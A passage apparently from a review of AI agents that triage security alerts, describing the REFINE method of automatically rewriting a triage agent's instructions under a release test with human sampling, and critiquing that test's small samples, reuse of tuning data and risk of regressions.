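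Evidence from live use is rare. Ndichu and colleagues classify AACT as a deployment in a real SOC, but their survey also lists triage designs tested only in simulation. A brief search found no published account of how well staged rollout or rollback worked for a triage model.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) proposes an automatic release test for a triage agent. Software rewrites the agent's instructions and accepts a version only if the agent using it escalates every attack among 100 past alerts. If no version passes, all alerts go to people. After release, people check samples of the closed alerts, and a single missed attack triggers a new rewrite.

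Chen and colleagues tested the method on four types of recorded alert from a large company's SOC, and the software found a version that passed for each type. On 150 later alerts of each type, the agent caught every attack in three types but missed 19% in the fourth, which concerned suspicious processes on machines. For alerts about stolen password hashes, it caught all 19 attacks, but the share of harmless alerts it closed fell from about 90% to 47%. This adds work for analysts but is safer than missing attacks.

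Passing the release test is weak evidence because two of the four sets contained only 8 or 9 attack alerts. Even if the agent caught eight out of eight new attacks, its miss rate could be as high as 31%. The eight attacks in the test weren't new, because the software had already used them to tune the instructions.

REFINE also replaces its test alerts with recent ones at every rewrite, so outdated standards don't persist. For example, an address that once justified escalation may be harmless after the company blocks it. But a new version could miss an attack that an earlier one caught. An auditor can ask the company to keep its confirmed attacks as a permanent test set and to have an analyst regularly check which of them still call for escalation.
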